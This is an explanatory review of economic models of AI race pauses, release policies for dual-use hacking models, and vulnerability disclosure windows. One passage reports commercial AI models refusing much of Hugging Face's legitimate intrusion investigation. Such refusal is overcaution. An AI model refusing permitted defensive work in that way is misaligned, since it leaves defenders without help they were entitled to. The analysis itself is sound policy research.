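In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, it advances by about 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. When the leader halts, the follower's own research continues as before, but diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn from the leader. With half the gap closed, diffusion supplies only 6.6 points a month. The follower covers the first 50 points in less than four months and needs more than eight for the rest, so its catch-up time is 12 months even though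 its lag was six.

In general, if a is the speed of the follower's own research and G is the gap when the leader halts, the catch-up time is (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a). A follower that learned nothing from the leader would move at a constant speed and catch up in six months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input, however. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, where both numbers are judgements. Gan then calculated the mix of research and diffusion that would make them consistent. In the constant-speed version, diffusion must account for 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, the share is 81 percent, and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share in the constant-speed version is 94 percent for a four-month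 lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag, but nobody has measured any of these shares.

The six-month lag has some outside support. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. But the same article gives some reason to doubt the 12-month catch-up time. It estimates that China has about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, or 6 percent, while Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a sixteenth of the computing power gives a quarter of the leader's speed, about twice what the model assumes. In the closest case Gan calculated, the follower catches up in 9.1 months. The comparison is rough, because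 total computing power includes chips that serve customers, but it suggests that 12 months could be too long.

A leader that slows down without stopping also loses some of its lead. If the leader in the constant-speed example cuts its pace from 16.7 to 10 points a month, the follower never overtakes it, because the follower's own research is slower than that. But the gap shrinks towards about half its original size, and the leader could then halt for only about eight months before the follower caught up.

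### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries instead agree to pause, the gap between their models no longer changes, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that secretly breaks the agreement after two years starts from the same level as before but does research four times as fast. The time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

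This limits how long a voluntary agreement can last. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement. Secretly advancing is worth 3.2 to a country if its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if inspectors discover it. In the latter case, the rival resumes development and the two race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

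Inspectors have to discover a violation before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, they must inspect more intensively, which raises the cost to both countries. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so neither will accept inspections that cost it more than that. With the monitoring cost that Gan chose, inspections exceed this limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

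The date is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the monitoring cost moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. The date would be month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart after a discovery or computing power doubled every three months. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. A commitment by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research would move the date later, to month 25.5, because it makes keeping the agreement more valuable.

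Gan acknowledges that the values the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence, though they matter a good deal. When Gan replaced the assumed risks with the higher ones from the paper's catastrophe scenario, an agreement was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to tolerate cheating, so its threat to resume development would not deter anyone.

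The agreement model also treats a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower's cheating would not be decisive if all that mattered was which side reached that level first, but the shrinking catch-up time would be a real constraint if the follower could do serious damage or gain a lasting advantage while ahead.

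### Slowing research or slowing diffusion

Export controls on chips mainly reduce a follower's own research, whereas better security and limits on copying reduce diffusion. In the constant-speed version, a small percentage cut in own research adds about that percentage of the lag to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds about that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lag is six, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With the same catch-up time and a lag of eight months, the cut adds about 0.8 months if it is made to own research and 0.4 if it is made to diffusion. With a lag of four months, it adds about 0.4 and 0.8 months respectively.

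Gan also tried larger changes in the full model:

| Change for the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion gains the most time of these changes, but it is a much larger intervention than slowing research by a quarter. Gan does not model what any of the changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

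Halving diffusion could be particularly difficult. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* recounts a report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American export law did not forbid this, even though the parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties. OpenAI later suspended users connected to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, which means training a rival model on its models' answers. To prevent this, a company has to know who is behind each account, and it may find out only after the rival has collected many answers.

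Gan's equation leaves out the theft or publication of weights, which closes the whole gap at once. Under the equation, a group with no research ability of its own would never quite catch a leader that has halted, but in practice it could download an equivalent model the day somebody releases one. The catch-up times therefore apply to rival developers. For criminals and other small groups, the difficulty of getting a finished model matters more.

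The best type of restriction also depends on which risk it is meant to reduce. Gan's 2.9 extra months from halving diffusion delay a single rival, which could be valuable if that rival's arrival is the main danger, but they remove only about a quarter of one actor-year. If the danger comes from thousands of smaller actors, raising the cost of acquisition could remove far more actor-years, even if the rival state pays the higher price.

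## Release policies when some groups are delayed longer than others

Withholding a hacking model from rivals or potential attackers also delays the software maintainers, hospitals and small companies that could have used it to repair their own systems. If well-resourced attackers find another way to get the capability before these defenders do, the restriction delays protection longer than it delays attacks. Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion in 2026 and turned to an open-weight model after the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work.

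*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology and closed models make possible. It also recommended specifying the attackers and their resources, because a lone hacker and a state work differently. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the marginal-risk comparison into a welfare model of release. Commey is the preprint's only author and used AI tools to develop the text and code. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, though the published formulas do reproduce the main results from them.

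### Three groups and four policies

A laboratory already has a dual-use model and has to decide how to release it. Its decision affects three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries have the means to look for a substitute if the laboratory restricts the model.
- Opportunistic adversaries mostly act only when access is easy.
- Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

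A substitute can come from independent development, theft, a leak, distillation, access bought through an intermediary, or a competitor's release. The last is hard for any one company to prevent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

While access is restricted, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. These are hazard rates for gaining access, not for suffering harm, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for separate routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.5 for theft and 0.45 for independent development has a λ_S of 0.95, which is Commey's baseline total for sophisticated adversaries. Their average wait is therefore 1.05 years. The baseline λ_D is 0.70, so defenders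 wait 1.43 years on average.

Most of the analysis takes the rates as given. In an extension, they depend on how hard each group chooses to search for access, weighing its value against the effort required. Adversaries are then faster if they value access more or are better at getting around restrictions.

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model and decides who may use it. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model now, and the laboratory publishes the weights after τ years. Under the other two policies, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

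The welfare of each policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b − H(t)] dt − I,

where ρ is the discount rate, b is the yearly benefit to legitimate users and H(t) is the yearly harm. I is a one-time cost for losses that are hard to reverse, such as those that follow because nobody can recall published weights. Yearly harm has two parts. One depends on how far the capability of sophisticated adversaries exceeds that of defenders, and it rises faster as that gap widens. The other is misuse by opportunistic adversaries.

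### Who gains more access from release

An adversary that obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. Averaged over the possible values of T, a group's access under restriction is

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

Discounted access under restriction rises with λ, so adversaries get more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With the baseline ρ of 0.35, immediate release would give each group 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, so adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95.

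That result counts a year of access equally for both sides. Commey's second proposition allows the capability to be more useful to one of them. If it is worth q to a group, immediate release raises the group's expected capability at a future date H by

q × e^(−λH),

because e^(−λH) is the chance that the group would otherwise still be waiting. At the baseline, q is 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. One year after release, the adversaries have gained 0.43 and the defenders 0.47. For dates less than about seven months after release, the adversaries gain more, because few members of either group would have found a substitute by then and the capability is more useful for attack.

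Other inputs produce very different results. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the capability is equally useful to both, then after one year release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Even if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, release adds slightly more to adversaries when the capability is five times as useful to them. Opportunistic adversaries gain almost the full value of the capability in every case, since few of them would have found a substitute.

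### When open release wins

Commey derives a threshold for λ_S from a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do. Suppose first that sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, and that controlled access would then be better than open release. Let θ be the size of that advantage divided by the total discounted harm these adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. If θ lies between 0 and 1, open release becomes the better policy once λ_S exceeds

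λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

If ρ is 0.35 and θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so control is better only if sophisticated adversaries would wait more than 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.75, their average wait must be more than about 11 months, and if θ is 0.9, four months is enough.

Faster substitution favours open release only by making control less effective, not by making release less harmful. If opportunistic misuse or the one-time cost is large enough, θ exceeds 1 and control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Large enough benefits make open release better even if those adversaries never find a substitute.

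Small defenders also matter, because outside maintainers know codebases and local systems that a selected group may not cover. Commey represents this with a "reach" of 1.00 under open release, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 0.18 under controlled access. More productive outside participation strengthens the case for open release, provided that defenders really do reach more systems that way. The three reach values largely determine the result, and nobody has measured them.

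Default safeguards also matter, even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective. The 62 percent figure may be too high, because removing safeguards is often cheap and one skilled person could publish the altered version for everyone. If the safeguards deterred nobody and the other baseline values stayed the same, controlled access would be the best of the four policies.

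### Will defenders deploy in time?

A defender-first window protects anyone only if the selected defenders finish their work before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey assumes that deployment also happens at a constant rate, μ. The chance of success is then

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

At the baseline, the deployment rate μ is 2.5 a year (an average wait of just under five months) and the substitution rate λ_S is 0.95 a year. A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70 percent. The first factor is the chance that deployment comes before substitution, and the second is the chance that at least one of them happens before the window closes. If deployment takes two years on average and substitution three months, μ is 0.5 and λ_S is 4, and the chance of success falls to 11 percent.

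| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No end date | 72% | 11% |

A longer window adds little once most of the cases defenders can win have been decided. Extending it beyond a year can add at most two percentage points to the baseline chance that defenders win. Faster deployment would help much more, since doubling μ to 5 raises the chance with a one-year window to 84 percent.

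The formula treats the selected defenders as a single organisation. If ten defenders work independently at the baseline rate and an attacker can get in through any one of them, all ten have to finish before the substitute arrives. The chance of that is only about 36 percent, even if the window never closes. The formula also leaves out repairs that don't work, organisations that never receive the model, and leaks caused by the window. Commey recommends tying the public release to results, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to a date alone.

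### Which group carries which risk

Sophisticated adversaries pose something close to first-arrival risk. The model represents them as a single group that either has the capability or doesn't. They add to yearly harm from when they first obtain the capability for as long as they have it, and later arrivals add no further harm. Opportunistic adversaries pose per-actor risk, because open release affects harm mainly by increasing the number of people who can act.

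The right value of λ_S depends on whether the first adversary to find a substitute creates all of the danger or each adversary adds its own share. Suppose ten sophisticated adversaries each independently find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. If the first to succeed creates all of the danger, the relevant rate is the sum, 9.5 a year, and the first substitute arrives after about five and a half weeks on average. The chance that a one-year window succeeds then drops from 70 percent to 21 percent, so using the rate for a typical adversary would badly overstate the protection. If each adversary adds its own share of the danger, the 70 percent figure still applies to each of them, and the window retains most of its value.

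Commey's model simplifies the per-actor risk even more. Opportunistic misuse causes the same amount of harm every year from release, and defences are never complete. A one-year delay therefore removes one year of misuse at that constant rate. In the earlier example, where the number of actors grew tenfold a year, the delay removed the final year before the defences were ready, which contained about nine-tenths of the actor-years. Commey's model cannot produce that kind of gain, so it may undervalue delay when a capability would spread quickly but defenders are close to finishing.

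The one-time loss from open release behaves like a first-arrival risk that never declines. Society incurs the full loss on the day the weights become public, so a window reduces it only through discounting.

### The baseline and the 2,048 points

In the baseline case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It beats immediate release with safeguards by only 0.045 in the model's arbitrary welfare units.

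At the baseline, that lead comes from keeping opportunistic adversaries out, which gains 0.27 compared with immediate safeguarded release, and from postponing the one-time cost, which gains 0.17. The window loses 0.22 in forgone benefits and 0.17 in an assumed cost of waiting. The head start for selected defenders does not explain the lead. The contest between sophisticated adversaries and defenders contributes about −0.01, because the policy also delays defenders outside the selected group, which offsets the benefit of delaying the adversaries.

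The discount rate also has a large influence. At 35 percent a year, a loss a year away counts for only 70 percent of the same loss today. A rate this high could represent a capability that soon goes out of date, but the paper presents it only as an illustration. At 5 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, immediate safeguarded release beats every window of up to two years.

To see how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey evaluated the four policies at 2,048 combinations of input values, spread evenly across each input's range. The original version of the paper varied eleven inputs, and the revised version varied thirteen.

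| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best at, original version | Best at, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.8% of points | 43.6% of points |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 15.9% | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 8.2% | 6.8% |

The percentages in the last column measure what fraction of a chosen set of assumptions favours each policy. The 43.6 percent for safeguarded open release is therefore not the probability that it is the right policy. Commey chose the ranges that the points cover, and nothing suggests that every value in a range is equally likely or that the true values lie inside it. The exercise also varies each input separately, although some probably move together. For example, a new open-weight model would speed up substitution for both adversaries and defenders. Testing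 a million points would make the percentages more precise but would not add any evidence about the world.

The percentages depend on how wide the ranges are. In the original version, controlled access was best at 6.25 percent of points with narrow ranges and 30.4 percent with wide ones. The figure for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.6 to 16.6 percent. The revised version varies thirteen inputs but not the discount rate, which stays at 35 percent even with the widest ranges.

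The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. In the original version, controlled access was best at 0.8 percent of points in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.4 percent in the quarter with the most. The speed of adversary substitution, the focus of the first three propositions, had a weaker effect, with controlled access best at 25.7 percent of points in the slowest quarter and 11.4 percent in the fastest. Someone deciding whether to release a model might therefore learn more from a good estimate of how many people would misuse it casually than from a better one of how soon a rival state could match it. Neither quantity has been measured yet, as Commey notes.

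### Constant rates

A constant rate implies that a substitute that has not yet arrived is as likely to arrive in the twelfth month as in the first. That may be reasonable for theft, but it poorly describes developers who need several months to build an equivalent model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure from an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. These measured lags are shorter than the 12.6 months that the baseline assumes for sophisticated adversaries, and the AISI figures suggest that the lag may be shrinking.

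Commey warns against using such lags as values of λ_S, since a similar test score does not mean that an adversary can mount an attack with the model. An adversary may also have a faster route, such as theft. If the average wait really is six months and the rate is constant, λ_S is 2, and immediate safeguarded release beats every defender-first window when the other inputs stay at the baseline. If the wait is always exactly six months, a six-month window beats immediate release, with a welfare of −1.06 against −1.11. The window is worth more in this case because defenders can count on the whole six months.

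### Independence between groups

The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently, but a competitor's open-weight release could give both groups a substitute on the same day.

Suppose that such releases account for all of the defenders' baseline rate of 0.70 and for 0.70 of the adversaries' 0.95, and that the other 0.25 comes from private routes such as theft. Each group's average wait stays the same, so the formulas for discounted access and for the gain from release do not change. But the discounted time during which only the adversaries have the capability falls from 0.45 years to 0.18. Because harm rises more than proportionally with the gap between the two sides, the welfare of controlled access improves from −1.46 to −1.35. Controlled access still ranks third at the baseline, but the assumption of independence made it look somewhat worse than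 it should.

Assuming independence also ignores the possibility that one group's access to a model speeds up another's. Adversaries might search harder when they learn that selected defenders have a powerful model, or one thief might sell a stolen copy to others. Either would shorten the delay while defenders were relying on it.

### All-or-nothing access

In the model, a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing, but actual substitutes are often partial. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government evaluators rated Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, significantly below the best recent models at hacking but above GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model. A Russian press report, the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, describes hacking tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek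 model completed an average of 73 percent of the tasks, and a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners completed 81 percent.

If an adversary can already do 90 percent as much harm with the open-weight model, restricting the better one delays only the remaining 10 percent. But the few tasks that only the better model can do could be the ones that make a serious attack possible, in which case the open-weight model isn't an adequate substitute. An analyst can't tell which case applies from an average score, and so has to specify the fixed capability before estimating λ_S. The rate may differ between capabilities. For example, a model that finds flaws well may still be unable to carry out an intrusion unaided.

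Commey also tested delays of up to nine months between a model's public release and a group's effective use of it. Open release becomes less attractive when defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to use the model effectively, and more attractive when defenders are faster. Understaffed hospitals and utilities could easily be slower than a criminal group.

### What a laboratory would choose

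The ranking of the four policies is for society as a whole, whereas a laboratory in Commey's model maximises its own profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Controlled access protects subscription income even if it delays no attacker, so a laboratory may restrict a model for longer than is socially useful and present the decision as a security measure. A company that wants its model to become the industry standard has the opposite incentive, especially if others bear the harm from misuse. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models a game between attackers and defenders over software vulnerabilities, raises the possibility that a laboratory may also end a defender-first window early because waiting is expensive.

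## How long should defenders have a head start?

A laboratory deciding how long a head start to give defenders faces much the same choice as someone who finds a flaw in another company's software. Publishing the flaw immediately warns users but also informs attackers. Keeping it secret gives the vendor time to write a patch, but attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. Economists modelled this choice long before AI systems could find flaws.

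### The best deadline for disclosing a flaw

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled a game in which a planner acting in the public interest decides how long a software flaw stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. They found that the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the period of secrecy to get the patch released sooner. In some cases the vendor releases the patch on the day the secrecy ends.

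A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline does this. Suppose writing a patch in τ months costs the vendor 9/τ million dollars, because rushed work is more expensive. Attackers who find the flaw independently cost users $1 million for each month without a patch. The total cost, 9/τ + τ, is lowest at three months. But if the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, it minimises 9/τ + τ/4 and takes six months.

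Now suppose the planner publishes the flaw after three months, and attacks on the unpatched program then cost users $10 million a month. The vendor would bear $2.5 million of that, while an extra month of work would save it only $0.75 million, so it releases the patch at three months.

In one extension of their model, Arora and colleagues showed that a longer period of secrecy does not always lead to a better patch. In another, some users can protect themselves without a patch. This lets the planner set an earlier deadline, although those users can also leave everybody else worse off.

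In practice, vendors usually have 90 days to fix a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero waits that long before publishing the details, and it gives users another 30 days to install the patch if the vendor meets the deadline. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team also publicly names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw.

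### What AI changes about secrecy

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers don't already know about it, the vendor patches it before they find it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI weakens all three conditions.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that find and repair software flaws, cites an older estimate that other people find about 5.7 percent of privately held flaws each year. At a constant rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day period of secrecy is 1.4 percent. If AI raised the yearly figure to 50 percent, the 90-day chance would be about 16 percent. There are signs that the rate is rising. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts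 to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public.

In the simplified example, the best deadline shortens from three months to six weeks if the losses from independent discovery quadruple or the cost of writing patches falls by three quarters. However, vendors have not become noticeably faster at patching overall. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates reports to vendors, and found that the median time from report to patch stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

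The evidence on how soon attackers exploit a published flaw is mixed. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. But Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, and found that the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

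The two measures may differ partly because they treat slow attacks differently. Nobody can yet have exploited a flaw from 2026 after a delay of two years, so recent flaws seem to be exploited faster in the longer series. The 90-day limit avoids this problem but would miss a decline in slow attacks. AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. According to figures from the security company Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues, the average time from patch to first attack dropped from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

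Keeping each flaw secret achieves little if finding flaws becomes cheap enough. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that models of disclosure generally take the chance of finding a flaw as given. But a laboratory can change that chance for whole groups of firms by choosing who gets its AI model. Landolt and colleagues therefore made the laboratory the main decision-maker.

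### A race through two pipelines

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the laboratory moves first by choosing a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker must use the previous model until the window closes. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 weeks of the game.

One defender and one attacker then compete over up to three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on its model. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and develop a working exploit, after which it can attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it without having found the flaw first.

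Users install the patch at a steady pace that AI does not change, so a ninth of systems are protected after one week and all of them after nine. An attack does one unit of damage if no one has installed the patch, and less as more users install it.

Landolt and colleagues solved the game backwards from the final week, working out each side's best move in every possible situation. They repeated this for each window and selected the one with the highest payoff for the laboratory, which is

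defender's welfare − 0.05 × weeks for which the attacker has to wait.

The defender's welfare is negative because it consists of the damage from attacks plus a small cost for each of the defender's actions.

### Equal access and unequal access

If both sides always have the same model, moving from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The attacker can act only once a week, so this presumably means attacks rise from just over one week in four to about one in three. The defender's welfare improves only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Faster patching reduces the average loss per attack by about a quarter, which roughly offsets the extra attacks.

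Landolt and colleagues attribute this result to the defender's longer pipeline. A better model lets the defender ship sooner, but it also lets the attacker start sooner, and users still take nine weeks to install the patch.

The estimated success rates suggest that pipeline length is only part of the explanation. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With GPT-4o, the attacker needs about 39 weeks to find a flaw and develop an exploit, while the defender needs about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos, the attacker needs seven weeks and the defender ten. The defender fell behind with the newer model because the estimated rate of exploit development rose 6.5-fold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose just over threefold. If every rate had risen by the same factor, the defender would have stayed ahead.

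Giving the defender Mythos while the attacker remains on Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 raises welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowers the attack frequency to 0.26. A gap is expected to help the defender in this game, because any loss to the attacker is a gain to the defender and withholding the model from the attacker has no drawback except the assumed weekly cost. The size of the gain and the length of the best window are more informative, but both depend heavily on the inputs.

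### Where the 168 days come from

With two flaws, the best window for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it raises welfare by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a policy of this general kind.

The window ends at 24 weeks because most of the benefit comes before then. Keeping the attacker on the old model for the whole game would raise welfare by 3.75, only 0.27 more than the 24-week window does, while the additional 24 weeks of withholding would cost 1.2. Landolt and colleagues had to assume this cost because they had no public data on what a week's delay costs a laboratory. They tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. A high enough weekly cost would make immediate release the best choice.

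With a single flaw, the median window is 12 weeks. The table gives the single-flaw results for each step from one model to the next. Landolt and colleagues calculated the best window for each of 150 sets of success rates that varied around their central estimates. The last column is a simple calculation from those central estimates.

| New model (previous model) | Sets of rates favouring a window | Median best window | Average time for the defender to ship with the new model |
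|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

The best window is roughly as long as the defender needs to ship a patch. This probably explains why the window doubles when there is a second flaw, since the defender can work on only one flaw a week. Real companies have many engineers and many more than two flaws, so the 168-day result is a poor guide to how long an actual programme should last. Landolt and colleagues caution that they have identified a useful strategy rather than a precise duration.

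The success rates are also uncertain. Nobody has measured how often a model completes each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues used estimates from GPT-5.1. Five copies of it played security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and each estimated the rates for all five models from the same test results.

Differences between these personas determined how much the rates varied across the 150 sets, but those differences reflect only how much one model's answers change with the role it plays. If GPT-5.1's estimates of how test scores translate into weekly progress are wrong, the answers from all five personas are likely to be wrong in the same way. The 95 percent in the table is therefore a poor guide to the probability that a window was the right choice for Mythos.

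The installation rate does come from published data, but it looks too optimistic. Landolt and colleagues assumed that every system installs the patch within 63 days, but that figure is the average time organisations need to fix a flaw. If systems install the patch at a steady pace over 63 days, the average is only about 32 days. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that patches for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines. Slower installation would leave more systems exposed when the attacker gets the new model.

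It would also give the attacker more opportunity to work out the flaw from the patch. When installation is slow, the attacker develops up to 21 percent of its exploits this way with one flaw and 54 percent with two. If all users installed patches within about two weeks, the attacker would develop almost no exploits this way. Of the defender's own steps, writing and testing patches most affect whether attacks succeed.

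### An attacker who cannot find a substitute

Perhaps the most important simplification is that the attacker keeps using the old model until the window closes. It cannot steal the new one or switch to a rival's equivalent, because the game has only one laboratory. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

Commey assumed that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year. At that rate, an attacker has a 35 percent chance of finding one within 168 days, and the gap lasts 136 days on average. If the average wait for a substitute is six months, the chance is 60 percent and the gap lasts about 110 days. The open-weight models that AISI tested were four to seven months behind, so a public substitute might appear before a 168-day window closed.

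Leaving out substitutes therefore overstates both the benefit of a given window and the length of the best one. In the original game, the benefit of the 24th week roughly equals the 0.05 lost by waiting. If there is a 35 percent chance that the attacker already has a substitute by then, the benefit falls to about 0.03, so the laboratory should release the model sooner.

As with Commey's window, the error is much larger if all the danger comes from the first of several attackers to find a substitute. With ten independent attackers at the same rate of 0.95, the gap would last 38 days on average instead of 136.

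The game also has only one defender, who always gets the new model first, so it leaves out what other users, such as small maintainers and hospitals, would lose by waiting. Including those losses would probably favour a shorter window. On the other hand, the game covers only one release, so it also leaves out any lasting improvement that defenders might make during the head start.

### Discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks

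The defender in the pipeline game starts with at most three flaws and can eventually finish repairing them. In real software, developers keep adding new ones. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues modelled this as a queue in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026). New flaws appear at rate γ, and the defender discovers each one at rate δ. Discovered flaws then wait for a team that can patch them at rate μ. If the team can keep up with new flaws, the average time from discovery to patch is 1/(μ − γ).

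Meanwhile, attackers gather around each flaw that is still open. Each active attacker attracts others at a rate λ and leaves after exploiting the flaw, which happens at a rate θ. Other attackers arrive independently. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If λ is greater than θ, the expected number of attackers on an open flaw grows in the long run at the rate λ − θ. This is an extreme form of per-actor risk, because every attacker brings in more.

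The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

The chance that a flaw is still open falls exponentially with its age, at the slower of the two defensive rates, while the number of attackers targeting it grows exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than the chance falls, a few very old flaws attract so many exploits that the average number per flaw is infinite, even though most flaws may attract few or none.

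In Cosandal and colleagues' numerical example, new flaws appear at a rate of 0.8, the defender discovers each one at a rate of 0.25, and the team can patch at a rate of 1, so the net patching rate is 0.2. Attackers grow at 0.15, which is slower than both the discovery rate and the net patching rate. These inputs are illustrative. The table shows the effect of doubling some of the rates, and its middle three rows are calculated from the same formula.

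| What doubles | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| Discovery only | 16 |
| Patching only | 5 |
| Discovery and patching | 0.9 |
| Discovery, patching and the arrival of attackers | No limit |

Doubling everything raises attackers' growth from 0.15 to 0.55, because they arrive twice as fast but take as long as before to exploit a flaw and leave. The net patching rate rises from 0.2 to 1.2, which is fast enough, but discovery rises only from 0.25 to 0.5, so it becomes the bottleneck. To keep the average finite, the defender would have to discover flaws at least 2.2 times as fast as at the start, but patch them only about 1.35 times as fast.

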